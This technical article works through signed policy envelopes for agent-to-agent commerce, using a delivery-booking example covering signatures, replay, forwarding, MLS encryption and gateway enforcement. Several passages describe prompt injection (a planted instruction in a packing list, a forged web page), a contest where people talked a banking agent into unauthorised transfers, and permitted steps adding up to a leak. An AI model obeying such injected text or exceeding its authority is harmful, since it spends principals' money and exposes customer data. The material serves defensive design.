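| Governed Object (Chapman) | One message | Purpose, one expiry | Cost, approval, delegation, separate deletion deadline | Specified in an individual draft, with an open-source implementation in a small public network |
| Task authorization object (AGNTCY) | One task | Person, agents, task, actions, resources, expiry | Purpose, cost, approval threshold, deletion, delegation limit | Sketched |
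| Policy gates (Identity Machines) | One message | Agent identifier, token, context | No defined format for any of the six | Shipped as version 0.0.4, with the gates in separate software |
| Agent Card fields (Gomes Marques) | Every request to one agent | Trust score, retention period, reuse rights | Everything specific to one booking | Shipped, by the company's own account |
| Mandates (AP2) | One or more purchases | Goods, payees, amount per payment, total, dates, expiry | Purpose, deletion, delegation | Specified in version 0.2, with sample code and early pilots |

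No format has all six of A's terms. Combining AP2 with a Governed Object comes closest, but the data deadline would still be a problem.

### One expiry for two deadlines

A Governed Object has one expiry. The sender sets it as a number of seconds from issue, a fixed time, or both, in which case the earlier one applies. The receiver must reject an object that has already expired and must not keep the data beyond the expiry unless the law requires it.

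For the delivery, A needs separate deadlines for deleting the address and accepting the booking request. If A issues the request at 10:00 with a 15-minute expiry, B has to delete the address at 10:15, probably before it has planned the route. If A sets 24 hours instead, B may accept the request the next morning, when A may already have hired another carrier. The draft requires B to reject an object it has already accepted, which prevents B from booking the delivery twice from one object but doesn't prevent a late first use.

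Even a 15-minute expiry would not ensure that any booking happens within 15 minutes. The receiver checks the expiry when it processes the incoming object, and the draft does not require another check at booking. B could accept the request at 10:14 and commit A's money at 16:00. The field that limits authority therefore needs to refer to the commitment.

A can work around the single expiry by sending two Governed Objects, one with the booking instruction and one with the address. But the draft has no standard field to link them, so A would have to put a reference in the data and rely on B to follow it. Separate fields for the two deadlines would be simpler.

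Each deadline should also have only one field. Chapman's reference implementation originally ignored the number of seconds whenever a fixed time was present. A sender could give an object a 15-minute lifetime, add a date years away and keep it valid until then. The signature didn't prevent this because it covered both values. Chapman found the mistake with test cases based on the draft's text rather than the implementation's code. Using only a fixed time avoids the conflict and gives B and C the same deletion deadline, whereas "24 hours after receipt" would give C longer.

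If a person at A takes 40 minutes to approve the €600 booking, the original authority will have expired by the time B receives the answer, so the approval should come with a new envelope and a new deadline. In AGNTCY's proposed flow, the credential issuer similarly creates new authority for the approved action.

### The delivery envelope in full

With these changes, A's envelope could look like this:

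```
{
  "urn:example:policy-envelope:v2": {
    "id": "env-0093",
    "issuedAt": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
    "principal": {
      "organisation": "a.example",
      "requestedBy": "order-desk"
    },
    "task": "order:20417",
    "operation": {
      "skillId": "book-delivery",
      "actions": ["book", "request-clearance"],
      "resources": ["order:20417"]
    },
    "purpose": "delivery-booking",
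    "data": [{
      "item": "customer-address",
      "location": "/parts/1/data/deliverTo",
      "deleteBefore": "2026-10-08T10:00:00Z"
    }],
    "cost": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "maxTotalCents": "200000",
      "includes": ["freight", "duty", "fees"]
    },
    "approval": {
      "aboveCents": "50000",
      "countTogether": "same-shipment",
      "covers": "approved-commitment-only",
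      "ifNoAnswer": "refuse"
    },
    "commitBefore": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z",
    "delegation": {"furtherSteps": 1},
    "record": {
      "keep": ["envelope", "approvals", "confirmation"],
      "keepUntil": "2027-10-07T10:00:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The format is invented, like the shorter one before it, and the new fields make it version 2. A real envelope would add a signature and name its recipient.

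The task field contains A's order number because B's server creates the A2A task ID only after it receives the first message. The data entry has both a label and a location. The location points to the address in A's message, but C receives a different message from B, in which only the label still makes sense.

Amounts are in cents and stored as text, which avoids the unit problem and rounding. The `includes` list specifies that customs duty counts towards the €2,000. Under `approval`, `countTogether` prevents B from splitting a €600 shipment into two €300 bookings to stay below the threshold. If nobody at A answers, B must refuse the booking.

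The record has its own deadline because it has to outlast the address. A's six terms don't set that deadline, so the year here is only an example. The envelope describes the address without containing it, so B can keep the envelope after deleting the address. If B stores both in the same A2A message, it will have to separate them before deleting the address.

Without whitespace, this envelope is about 800 bytes. A signature and any payment mandates would add to that. AP2's sample pair of open and closed Payment Mandates is roughly two kilobytes for one $199 purchase. These sizes are manageable in a message body.

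### What B can learn from the envelope

The envelope reveals A's bargaining position. B learns that A can pay up to €2,000 and can accept a price of €500 or less without human approval. If the delivery would normally cost €350, B's pricing agent has a reason to quote €499. The terms may also reach C and stay in B's task history, where they could influence B's next quote.

Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because B has to read the envelope to apply it. Chapman's draft encrypts messages from one agent to the other, but that only stops gateways and brokers from reading them.

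AP2 reduces the problem by splitting the information between two mandates. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, and the companies that handle the payment receive the Payment Mandate, which contains the budget. However, AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a merchant that runs its own payment processor could see both. Older software may also reveal more. In *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a Rust library for using AP2 over A2A, for example, the shopping agent sends the merchant's agent an Intent Mandate that contains the user's purchase conditions.

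AP2 also requires selective disclosure. The issuer combines each value with a random salt, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent reveals only the values that a recipient needs, and the recipient recomputes their hashes to check that they match the signed list. A merchant doesn't have to learn which other shops the buyer would have accepted, and the issuer can add decoy hashes so that the merchant can't count those shops.

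But selective disclosure can't hide a limit from the party that has to check it. In AP2's sample, the allowed payees have separate hashes, but anyone who opens the mandate's conditions can read the $200 maximum. A third party could do the check instead, but B may still be able to find the limit. If A's agent automatically accepts any price within a hidden ceiling, B can start with a high quote and lower it until A accepts. Similarly, Chapman advises receivers not to explain rejections in detail, because a sender could use the reasons to discover which purposes a receiver accepts.

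A can avoid most of the disclosure by asking for a quote first. If B offers €420, A's software checks the price against the budget and the approval threshold, and A then sends B an envelope with a maximum of €420, which B already knows. This requires an extra exchange for every new price, including any customs charge that B didn't expect. B still needs the deletion deadline, the delegation limit and the time by which it must commit, since those terms govern B's own conduct. C also needs the deletion deadline, but it doesn't need A's freight budget.

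## Binding an envelope to its message, sender and recipient

A's envelope is still plain JSON, and any software that handles the message could have written or changed it. Before B spends A's money, it needs evidence that A set these terms, that they belong to this request and that A meant them for B.

### Why a secure connection is not enough

When A's agent calls B, encryption protects the connection and a token identifies the caller. Both protections end where the connection ends, often at a gateway that decrypts the request and sends it across B's network on a new connection. If faulty or compromised software at the gateway changes "200000" cents to "2000000", B's booking system receives a €20,000 ceiling that appears to come from an authenticated customer.

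The same problem arises if A later disputes a booking. B can produce a log entry for A's call and a stored copy of the envelope, but B controls both records and could have edited either. Chapman argues that transport authentication verifies a connection rather than the statements sent over it, so it leaves no evidence that outlasts the session or is independent of an intermediary's logs. It also gives C no evidence of what A sent, because C's connection is with B.

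A digital signature closes this gap. A computes the signature from the terms with a private key that only A holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it at any time and on any copy.

### Signing the terms together with the request

If A signed only the envelope, B would know that A wrote the terms but not which instructions they came with. The envelope names order 20417, yet someone could still change the weight or the destination in the rest of the message. Chapman's Governed Object therefore puts the data and the terms in one object with one signature. For the delivery it could look like this, with the long values shortened:

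```
{
  "version": 1,
  "id": "7d0c4c1e-...",
  "issuerDid": "did:key:z6Mk...",
  "issuedAt": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "semantic": {"schema": "https://a.example/delivery-request/v1"},
  "payload": {
    "request": {"action": "book", "order": "20417", "weightKg": "18"},
    "policy": { (A's terms) }
  },
  "governance": {
    "purpose": "delivery:booking",
    "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z"
  },
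  "signatureAlgorithm": "ed25519",
  "signature": "kX3v..."
}
```

The draft's `governance` member has fields only for purpose and expiry, so A's other terms go in the payload. The signature covers every member of the object except the last two. It doesn't cover anything else in the A2A message, such as a text part beside the object, so the instruction to book must also go in the payload.

Signature algorithms work on bytes, and the same JSON data can be written as many different byte sequences. A might send `{"maxTotalCents": "200000", "currency": "EUR"}`, and B's software might store it as `{"currency":"EUR","maxTotalCents":"200000"}`. The two mean the same thing, but a signature over one fails on the other. JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed tokens, avoids this by encoding the data as a fixed string before signing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and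 Erdtman, 2020) instead defines a single standard form for any JSON object, so the signed object can remain ordinary, readable JSON.

To produce that form, A's software removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the names in every object, including nested ones, and leaves lists in their original order. It writes numbers and text according to JavaScript's rules and encodes the result as UTF-8. A then signs those bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. B removes the two signature members from the object it received, builds the standard form of the rest and checks the signature against it, so the object's layout in transit doesn't affect the result.

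A2A 1.0 already uses this method for signed Agent Cards, and the guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site says both software kits it covers include the necessary functions. According to the documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library, Rust and Python would order the fields of the same card differently without JCS, and verification would break. JCS is an informational document, not an internet standard.

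B also needs A's public key, which a Governed Object includes in the signer's identifier. The identifier is a `did:key`, a type of decentralised identifier that consists of a short prefix and the encoded 32-byte key. B can decode the key without contacting a server, so it could still check A's signature years later, even if A had closed down. The drawback is that A can't change its key without changing its identifier. If a thief copies A's private key, B can't tell from the identifier that A has stopped using it. B also needs separate proof that the key belongs to retailer A.

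### Numbers and dates that break signatures

Floating-point numbers are the usual reason that a valid signature fails in another programming language. If the ceiling is the number 2000.0, JavaScript's standard function writes it as `2000` and Python's as `2000.0`. The extra characters change the signed bytes, so B rejects an unaltered envelope.

JCS requires JavaScript's number format, in which 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333, so a Python or Java program has to reproduce that format exactly. The algorithm is complex enough that Rundgren and colleagues leave it out of their document and refer implementers to existing code, such as Google's V8 engine. They also require numbers that JSON software doesn't handle reliably to be written as text, and they give a sum of money as an example. A's envelope already stores its amounts as text.

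Dates need similar care, even when sent as text. Some software converts a date to an internal type when it reads the JSON, and may then write `10:15:00Z` back out as `10:15:00.000Z`. This is the same moment but different bytes, so B's software should keep A's deadlines as plain text until it has verified the signature.

These faults make B refuse a genuine booking, which costs both companies business but doesn't let a forgery through. Duplicate names are more dangerous. If someone inserts a second `maxTotalCents` into A's signed object, the program that verifies the signature may keep A's original value and find the signature valid, while the booking system reads the raw text and uses the inserted value. JCS forbids duplicate names partly for this reason, so B should reject any object that has them. B should also give its other systems the data it verified, not the original text.

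### Six checks in a fixed order

The draft requires B to make six checks before it acts on a Governed Object, in this order:

1. **Structure.** B confirms that the object has all the required members, with the right types. This catches malformed objects before any other software tries to interpret them.
2. **Signature.** B decodes the public key from `issuerDid` and verifies the signature. This catches forgeries and alterations.
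3. **Sender.** If the object arrived in an encrypted session, B compares its signer with the member of the session that sent it. A mismatch reveals that one party is presenting another party's object as its own message.
4. **Expiry.** B compares the expiry with the current time, which catches instructions that are genuine but out of date.
5. **Replay.** B looks for the same signer and `id` among the objects it has already accepted. This catches a second copy of a genuine instruction, which has a perfectly valid signature.
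6. **Purpose.** B looks up the purpose in its own list for the system that is processing the object. This catches a genuine, current object in the wrong place, such as a delivery booking that reaches B's payroll system.

The order matters because the later checks rely on fields that B can trust only after verifying the signature. If B recorded an `id` before verifying the signature, anyone who knew the `id` of A's next object could send a fake with that `id` first, and B would then reject the real object as a duplicate.

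To detect replays, B must remember each accepted pair of signer and `id` for at least the longest lifetime it allows. A 15-minute limit keeps this list short. B would have to remember an object with no expiry forever, so the draft recommends that receivers set their own maximum lifetime.

The draft doesn't address a gap that arises when a service runs on several servers at once, as many do. If two copies of A's €420 booking reach two of B's servers at the same time, both servers may search the list before either has added to it, and B books twice. Agent Guild, a small vendor with its own signed envelope for A2A, requires receivers to look up and record the envelope in a single indivisible step, in storage that survives a restart, before they do anything with consequences. It considers a list in one program's memory suitable only for tests.

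Replay protection also complicates honest retries. Suppose A's connection drops just after B accepts the booking. A's agent resends the same object, and B rejects it. Since the draft discourages receivers from revealing why they rejected an object, A may not be able to tell whether the first copy succeeded. If A signs a new object with a new `id`, it risks a second delivery. Before doing that, A should list its tasks on B's server and look for the booking.

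A message may wait in a queue when the receiving agent isn't running. *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a companion draft, covers this case and aims to stop an agent from acting on forged or expired messages when it wakes. The main draft requires receivers to make the six checks when they take a message out of the queue, even if they also made them when it went in. If B's agent is asleep from 10:05 until 11:00, only the later checks will catch that A's authority ran out at 10:15.

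### Could C accept an object that A sent to B?

None of the signed members specifies a recipient or an A2A task. Suppose B doesn't support encrypted sessions, so A sends its Governed Object with no encryption beyond the normal HTTPS connection. B then sends an exact copy to C.

C finds the structure correct and A's signature valid. It skips the sender check, which applies only in an encrypted session. The object hasn't expired, and it isn't on C's list of accepted objects, which is separate from B's. The remaining check is on the purpose, and C may well accept "delivery:booking", since customs clearance is part of many deliveries. If C accepts only customs purposes, B could send the copy to another freight company instead.

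So the object could pass every applicable check at C, and C could treat it as an order from A. B and C would then each have a signed budget of €2,000, and A could owe €4,000. A badly configured gateway could cause this by forwarding the object by mistake, even if B is honest.

The draft does require C to authenticate its caller, so C knows that the request came from B. In Chapman's reference implementation, the caller's token also names the web address it is meant for, which prevents B from reusing A's token at C. But B can still call C with its own valid token. The draft warns that a signature doesn't show who sent an object, but outside an encrypted session it doesn't require C to compare the caller with the signer. If C made that check anyway, it would reject the copy.

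Email had this problem decades ago. Messages were commonly signed and then encrypted, so a recipient could decrypt a message and encrypt it again for someone else with the original signature intact. A draft on secure email from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, gives the example of Alice, who signs "Meet me at 7" and sends it to Bob. Bob forwards it to Charlie, who turns up for dinner believing Alice invited him. Alice should have included Bob's name in the message she signed.

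The groups that wrote the email standards knew about the flaw and left it in, according to *How Did This Happen?* in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. One reason was that senders could already put the recipient's name in the signed text. Another was that context, such as a "Dear Bob" at the top, would usually expose the trick. Such context is less likely to help an agent, since its software reads only the fields it knows. According to another passage in Dr. Dobb's, forwarding isn't really a flaw for messages that are signed but not encrypted, because encryption misleads people into thinking a message was meant for them. That reasoning doesn't help C's software, which accepts the object because the required checks succeed.

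A could prevent the mix-up by signing more information, but the options differ in what they stop.

| What A also signs | Does it stop C from accepting B's copy? | Does it tie the object to one piece of work at B? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient: B's `did:key` | Yes, if C compares it with its own identifier | No |
| Audience: the web address of B's service | Yes, if C compares it with its own address | No |
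| A2A message ID | No, because B can use the same ID when it calls C | Partly, because the rest of the message could still change |
| A2A task ID | Yes, because C has no task with that ID | Yes, but B creates the ID only after A's first message |
| Hash of the whole message | No, because B can copy the whole message | Yes |

A recipient or audience field binds an envelope to its intended recipient, B. A recipient identifier stays valid if B moves its service to a new address, while an audience address stays valid if B changes its key. Task binding prevents an approval from being reused for a different task at the same recipient. If a person at A approves a €600 booking while the task is paused, the signed approval should contain the task ID so that nobody can use it for another €600 booking at B.

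Agent Guild's envelope combines these protections. It includes the recipient, a purpose, an expiry, a single-use value, the A2A message ID and a hash of the message. To check the hash, the receiver removes only the envelope from the message's metadata, converts the rest of the message to JCS form and recomputes the hash. The hash would therefore cover A's six terms if they were elsewhere in the metadata, as well as the task ID in any follow-up message. However, if a gateway adds anything to the message, even a tracking number, the envelope becomes invalid. The extension's sample declaration gives A2A 0.3 as the protocol version, so the extension may need changes for version 1.0.

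In a Governed Object, A has to put the recipient inside the payload. The draft lists exactly which top-level members the signature covers, so a new `recipient` member beside `payload` would be unsigned and B could replace it. A could write:

```
"payload": {
  "recipient": "did:key:z6Mk...",
  "messageId": "msg-417",
  "request": { ... },
  "policy": { ... }
}
```

A can take B's identifier from the signature on B's Agent Card, if B signs the card with the same key. The payload's schema must then require receivers to reject an object addressed to someone else. C's software may not support that schema, and the six checks don't cover the recipient. Adding a standard recipient field and a seventh check to the draft would be more reliable.

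### Encrypted sessions with MLS

The draft also offers end-to-end encryption using Messaging Layer Security (MLS), so that only the two agents can read the object. MLS is a protocol for encrypted conversations between two or more members, described in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (RFC Editor, 2023).

A's agent first fetches a KeyPackage, a signed bundle of B's public keys and identity, from B's server. It creates a group, adds B and sends B a Welcome message that lets B's agent work out the group's shared secrets. A's agent then encrypts its Governed Object and sends it as a part of an ordinary A2A message. Gateways and brokers can still see which agents are communicating, when, and how much they send. MLS keeps replacing its keys, so someone who steals the current ones can't read earlier messages and loses access to later ones after the members refresh their keys.

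Encryption is generally optional, but the draft forbids agents from sending each other personal or confidential data unencrypted when they could set up an MLS session. If B supports MLS, A must therefore use it to send the customer's address.

An MLS session also makes the sender check possible. If B sends A's object to C in a session between B and C, C sees that A signed the object but B sent it, and rejects it. This works only if B can't join the session under A's name. Each member presents a credential, and the simplest kind is what the standard calls "a bare assertion of an identity", which MLS leaves the application to verify. Unless the application does so, B could put A's identifier in its own credential, and C would find that the signer and sender matched.

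The draft prevents this by requiring the public key inside the `did:key` identifier to be the same one that verifies the member's signatures on MLS messages. B can copy A's identifier, but it can't sign messages with A's private key, and C must reject a credential if the two public keys differ. MLS has the same rule for X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use.

Chapman acknowledges that a thief who obtains the single key can both join sessions as A and sign new terms in A's name. The draft recommends keeping the key in hardware or software that never lets it leave the device. In MLS sessions that use a signature algorithm other than Ed25519, the two keys can't be equal, so the member would have to sign its MLS key with its identity key. The draft hasn't yet defined a format for that proof, so for now agents that need this protection have to use the Ed25519 option.

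Even with matching keys, MLS doesn't replace a recipient field. B can decrypt A's object and send it to C unencrypted outside the session, where the sender check no longer applies. C could refuse all unencrypted objects, but that wouldn't solve the problem in groups with more than two members. If A sends its object to a group that includes B and a rival freight company, both receive it from A and can accept it.

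This happens because A's signature on the object doesn't depend on the session. MLS also signs each message, and its signature is valid only for a particular group and period, but B discards it along with the encryption. Davis's *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS* found that in all the repairs for email, the inner layer of protection depended on the outer one. Including the recipient in what A signs would create that link here, and unlike the MLS signature, it would stay with the object when B stores it as evidence.

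### One author and one implementation

The Governed Object comes from an individual Internet-Draft by Luke Chapman of Qwixl. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no IETF working group has adopted this one. Its intended status is experimental. Chapman published the first version in July 2026 and had reached version 03 by 1 August. No later version had appeared by late August, and version 03 expires on 2 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

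The only reference implementation is called Atom. Chapman reports successful tests between two separate processes, but processes that run the same code share its mistakes. For example, Atom's documentation described one message format incorrectly, but this never caused a failure because Atom both wrote and read the messages. Chapman says only a second implementation, in another language, would have exposed the error.

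The same concern applies to the signatures. Atom sorts and formats JSON with its own function, and Chapman has put off adopting a full JCS library. The published test cases also follow Atom's method, so a program could pass all of them and still format a floating-point number differently from a strict JCS implementation. The test cases cover altered, expired and repeated objects, forbidden purposes and mismatched keys, but not objects that reach the wrong recipient, because the draft gives a receiver no way to recognise them.

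## Checking the envelope at the sender, gateway, receiver and tool

A valid signature shows who set the terms, but B still needs a component that compares them with what B's agent is about to do. That check can run in four places: at A before it sends the request, at B's gateway, in the server that runs B's agent, and at the tool that makes the booking.

| Place | What it can read | What it can stop | What it misses |
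|---|---|---|---|
| Sender (A's own outgoing gateway) | The full request, A's budget and A's rules for its agents | A request that A's agent had no right to make | Everything B does afterwards |
| B's gateway | Headers, the caller's credentials and any unencrypted part of the body | A request with missing, malformed or expired terms, before a language model reads it | How B's agent interprets the request; traffic on other routes |
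| Receiver (the server that runs B's agent) | The task, its history, the running total and the agent's next step | Any step outside the terms, including a request to C | Side effects inside the tools |
| Tool | The exact operation, its arguments and the time | The booking itself | The reason for the call, and often A's identity |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this table. Moving a check from the model toward the resource gives it more power to enforce its decision but less context about the task. The paper therefore recommends checks at several layers.

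### A's request at each check

At 10:00, A's agent is about to send B the order, the customer's address and the envelope. The agent should not hold the key that signs the envelope. In *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that do business for companies, the buyer and the seller each run a policy gateway to which agents submit their proposed actions. A's gateway would identify the agent, use its credential to determine which identity it may sign for, and check the action against A's limits on actions, trading partners and total exposure. If a forged web page had led A's agent to use an unknown freight company, the gateway would not sign and the address would never leave A. The design is only a proposal, but A could adopt it on its own, and this check works even when B ignores policy envelopes.

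B's gateway receives the request next. It authenticates the caller, verifies A's signature, and confirms that the envelope has the required fields and that the 10:15 deadline hasn't passed. It also looks up "book-delivery" in B's rules for A. The gateway blocks a request that fails any of these checks, so any malicious instruction in its text never reaches B's language model.

The server that runs B's agent makes the six receiver checks and then monitors the work. Suppose B's agent obtains a freight price of €420 and C quotes €120 for clearance. A's envelope applies its €500 limit to the combined costs of a shipment, so the €540 total needs a person's approval. The server detects this because it keeps a running total. Each amount alone is below €500 and would pass the checks in the system that pays it.

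If C quotes €60 instead, the total is €480 and the agent may proceed. It calls the tool `create_shipment`, but C was slow to quote, so the call arrives at 10:16, after A's deadline. The earlier checks all took place before the deadline, so only a check at the tool can stop this booking. That check needs A's deadline, but *Authorization Architectures* notes that a service often has access only to the identity of the credential's holder, which here is B's agent. B therefore has to pass A's terms along with the call.

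*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools. Every tool call goes through the gateway, which holds the signed authorisation for the session, so the model can't avoid the check by wording its output differently. The booking system also keeps its own access rules.

### The rule for a single hop

B's software should allow an action only if it falls within all three of the following:

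- **B's own policy:** what B lets a customer like A do.
- **A's verified authority:** what A's credentials and the signed limits on cost and time permit.
- **The declared operation:** the skill, actions and resources that A named for this request.

In set notation, with each item as a set of actions:

```
allowed = B's policy ∩ A's verified authority ∩ declared operation
```

Four possible actions give different results.

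| What B's agent is about to do | B's policy | A's authority | Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book order 20417 for €420 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Book order 20417 for €600 | Yes | Only with approval | Yes | Pause |
| Redirect another of A's parcels | Yes | Yes | No | Pause or refuse |
| Amend a customs declaration that A named | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The last row shows why a declaration can narrow authority but never widen it. A's agent, or an attacker who controls it, can add "amend-declaration" to the list, but the action stays outside the intersection because B's policy doesn't include it. B can therefore use a declaration from a caller it doesn't fully trust. AGNTCY bases the same rule on A2A's guide to extensions, which forbids an extension from bypassing an agent's main security controls.

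If B treats a missing declaration as no restriction, anyone who can delete the whole declaration in transit can restore the wider authority that A had given up. A's signature doesn't prevent this if the attacker removes the signed envelope too. When a client has agreed to send declarations, B should therefore refuse any of its requests that lack one.

B also has to apply the rule at each action. AGNTCY's access-control software evaluates its policy when an agent calls a tool, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. If B suspends A's account at 10:05, a booking at 10:06 fails even though A's token is still valid.

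### Why ordinary code should decide

B could put A's terms in its model's prompt and tell the model to obey them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a prompt makes violations less likely but cannot block them. A planted instruction in a packing list could override the prompt, and the same request might succeed on one run and fail on the next. Ordinary code gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

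*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) specifies such an enforcement point in detail. The enforcement point verifies the token's signature, rejects tokens from a revoked policy version, and confirms that the token matches the exact operation and parameters. It also checks the expiry, prevents a second use, and checks whether the holder is on a quarantine list. It blocks the action if any check fails, and does not try to interpret intent.

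That precision has a drawback when the request contains free text. A's agent might declare "book-delivery" for order 20417 and write, "Book this order, and tell me which other retailers ship to the same address." Code can check the declared skill and order number, but it can't reliably detect the second request in the message. Only a language model could attempt that, and it could make a mistake or follow instructions hidden in the text.

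B's code can instead compare the declaration with each tool call the agent makes. A search of other retailers' shipments would fall outside "book" and "request-clearance", so the code would block it. But if data about those shipments was already in the agent's memory from an earlier job, the agent could answer without calling a tool. B would have to keep such data out of the agent's context or inspect the reply. B can also have a second model look for mismatches, as long as that model can only pause or refuse requests, not approve ones the code has rejected.

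### What B does about a mismatch

B's response depends on which condition failed. If B's own policy forbids the action, nobody at A can authorise it, so B should reject the request. If the action exceeds A's authority or declaration, a person at A may be able to approve it, so B can pause the task in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` with a message that names the action.

Under A2A's working draft, entering this state doesn't authorise anything by itself, so B's software has to wait for a decision it can verify. AGNTCY's software already has a shorter pause, in which it holds one tool call, notifies a registered device and waits for an answer. AGNTCY has proposed connecting this pause to the A2A state, but the link doesn't exist yet.

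B should compare the whole plan with the terms before its first irreversible step. If B's agent books the truck before finding that clearance will take the total above €500, refusing at that point leaves someone paying for a truck that can't cross the border.

B also has to decide how much to explain when it refuses a request. The Open Agent Passport returns a code such as `oap.limit_exceeded` with a readable explanation, which helps an honest agent correct its request. But rejections can also reveal policy, as Chapman warns. B can satisfy both concerns by naming the term if one of A's own terms caused the refusal, and giving only a general refusal if B's policy did.

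### Affinidi's gateway

Affinidi, an identity software company, sells a gateway that applies many of these checks to A2A traffic. According to Affinidi's *A2A protocol*, the gateway first checks the request's A2A version and identifies the operation. It then validates extension data in the message's metadata, identifies the calling agent and evaluates the operator's policies in Open Policy Agent, a policy engine. If the request passes, the gateway can add a credential before forwarding the message. It accepts A2A over JSON-RPC, so A would have to use that format instead of the plain HTTP form in the earlier sample.

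B can make A's envelope mandatory. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a setting that lists the extension URIs every incoming request must have. If one is missing, the gateway returns HTTP 400 before any policy or payment check runs. B can add a JSON schema for the extension's contents, which would catch an envelope with "2000 EUR" where B expects a whole number of cents. A schema can't verify A's signature or keep a running total, so B needs other code for those.

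A second setting controls what happens to each extension that passes through, in either direction:

- **Require** rejects a message that lacks the extension.
- **Allow** lets the extension through.
- **Strip** removes it without an error.
- **Reject** refuses any message that contains it.

By default, the gateway passes unlisted extensions through, but the operator can set it to strip them or reject the message. Stripping is dangerous for policy. If B's gateway strips unlisted extensions and B has forgotten to list A's, B's agent receives an ordinary booking request with no ceiling, and A's only clue is a missing echo. If the gateway rejected the message, A would at least know that something was wrong.

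The gateway also applies the response policy and extension rules to each event that B's agent streams back, before forwarding it. If an event fails, the gateway withholds it and ends the stream with an error event, because it has already sent the HTTP status. Suppose the agent reports "Booked for Thursday" and then includes another customer's address in its next update. The gateway can withhold the second event, but A has already received the first. A rule that examines one event at a time would also miss an address split across two events.

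On some routes between gateways, Affinidi's software collects the whole stream and returns it as a single response at the end. A's earlier precaution of using a stream to see quickly whether B echoed the extension's URI can then fail, because the response may arrive only after B has made the booking. On these routes, A should ask for an immediate return instead.

### When a gateway changes a signed message

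Affinidi's gateway can insert a credential and other data, such as a timestamp or request ID, into the messages it forwards. Each insertion invalidates a signature that covers the whole message, as Agent Guild's does, so B's server would reject a genuine booking because B's own gateway had changed it.

One solution is to sign only some of the metadata. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests a design for healthcare agents in which the sender creates a new signed envelope for every direct request. The signature covers the sender, receiver, message ID, time and a single-use value, together with a hash of the text and a hash of selected metadata fields. A gateway can add other fields without breaking the signature, but an attacker can also change those fields without breaking it. To protect its terms, A would need to include all of them in the selected fields, and B's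 software would have to ignore any terms outside those fields.

With a Governed Object, the gateway can add its data elsewhere in the message without breaking the signature. If a gateway must change something that A signed, it should verify A's signature first, keep the original and sign its own version. B's server then relies on the gateway's check of A's signature, but B still has the original as evidence in a dispute.

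Agent Cards have the same conflict. Affinidi's gateway replaces the endpoint addresses on B's card with its own so that callers keep going through it. If B signed the original card, its signature no longer matches, and the altered card looks to A's software just like the forged card in Ghumare's attack. B can avoid this by signing the card after the gateway's address is in place.

### When a gateway cannot read the message

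If A and B encrypt their messages end to end with MLS, the gateway can't change the envelope, but it can't read it either. It can still identify the caller, but it can't look up the encrypted declaration, check the ceiling or detect that a streamed answer contains someone else's address. AGNTCY offers two features that conflict in this way: access control based on named operations, and SLIM, a messaging system that encrypts with MLS.

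B has three ways to deal with this:

1. **Check after decryption.** B's server decrypts the message and checks it before passing anything to the model. The gateway becomes a basic filter.
2. **Let the gateway join the encrypted session.** It can then make every check, but a compromised gateway exposes the customer's address. This may be acceptable if B runs the gateway, since B receives the address anyway. It is harder to justify if an outside company runs it.
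3. **Leave a few fields unencrypted.** A puts the skill identifier and the expiry in readable metadata and repeats them inside the encrypted object. The gateway checks the outer copy, and B's server refuses the request if the two copies differ.

The third option is a good compromise for the delivery because "book-delivery" and a time of 10:15 reveal little, while the address and the €2,000 ceiling stay private. However, the gateway still can't inspect B's replies.

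### What the Open Agent Passport tests measured

The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call in the agent's runtime, and the tool doesn't run until the policy engine answers. Uchibeke designed the engine to fail closed, so it refuses the call if the passport is invalid, the requested capability is unknown or no policy covers the action. It also refuses if the authorisation service is unavailable, although an operator can turn off that last refusal during development. Anyone who controls the runtime can bypass the check. Using the passport over A2A is still only a proposal.

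In 1,000 requests to the cloud service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the caller's network time. A local version took 174 milliseconds, mainly because it had to start a separate Python process. Both delays are small for a booking that waits on a customs quote.

The security figures come from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest produced 4,437 policy decisions across 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

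These numbers are limited evidence about everyday policies, because the strictest passport had no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the engine would have refused an honest transfer as well. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the engine's decision, but not how well a realistic rule, such as A's €500 threshold, separates good bookings from bad ones. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest. Participants also chose which policy to attack, so the two groups may have differed.

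The passport's audit log is weaker than its access check. The engine signs each decision but writes the log entry afterwards, so a failure could leave a booking without a record. *Bounded Agents* instead blocks an action if it can't store the evidence. This suits A's requirement that B keep a record, but an outage in the log storage would stop every delivery.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

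Uchibeke acknowledges that the passport evaluates each tool call separately. An agent could therefore make many small transfers that together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals to address this.

Kaptein and colleagues argue more generally that steps that are harmless on their own may together be a leak, as when an agent reads confidential data from a database and then emails someone outside the company. In the delivery example, B's agent is allowed to read the customer's address to plan the route and to send monthly statistics to a marketing firm. A check that looks at each step alone can't detect that the agent read the address file before it sent the statistics.

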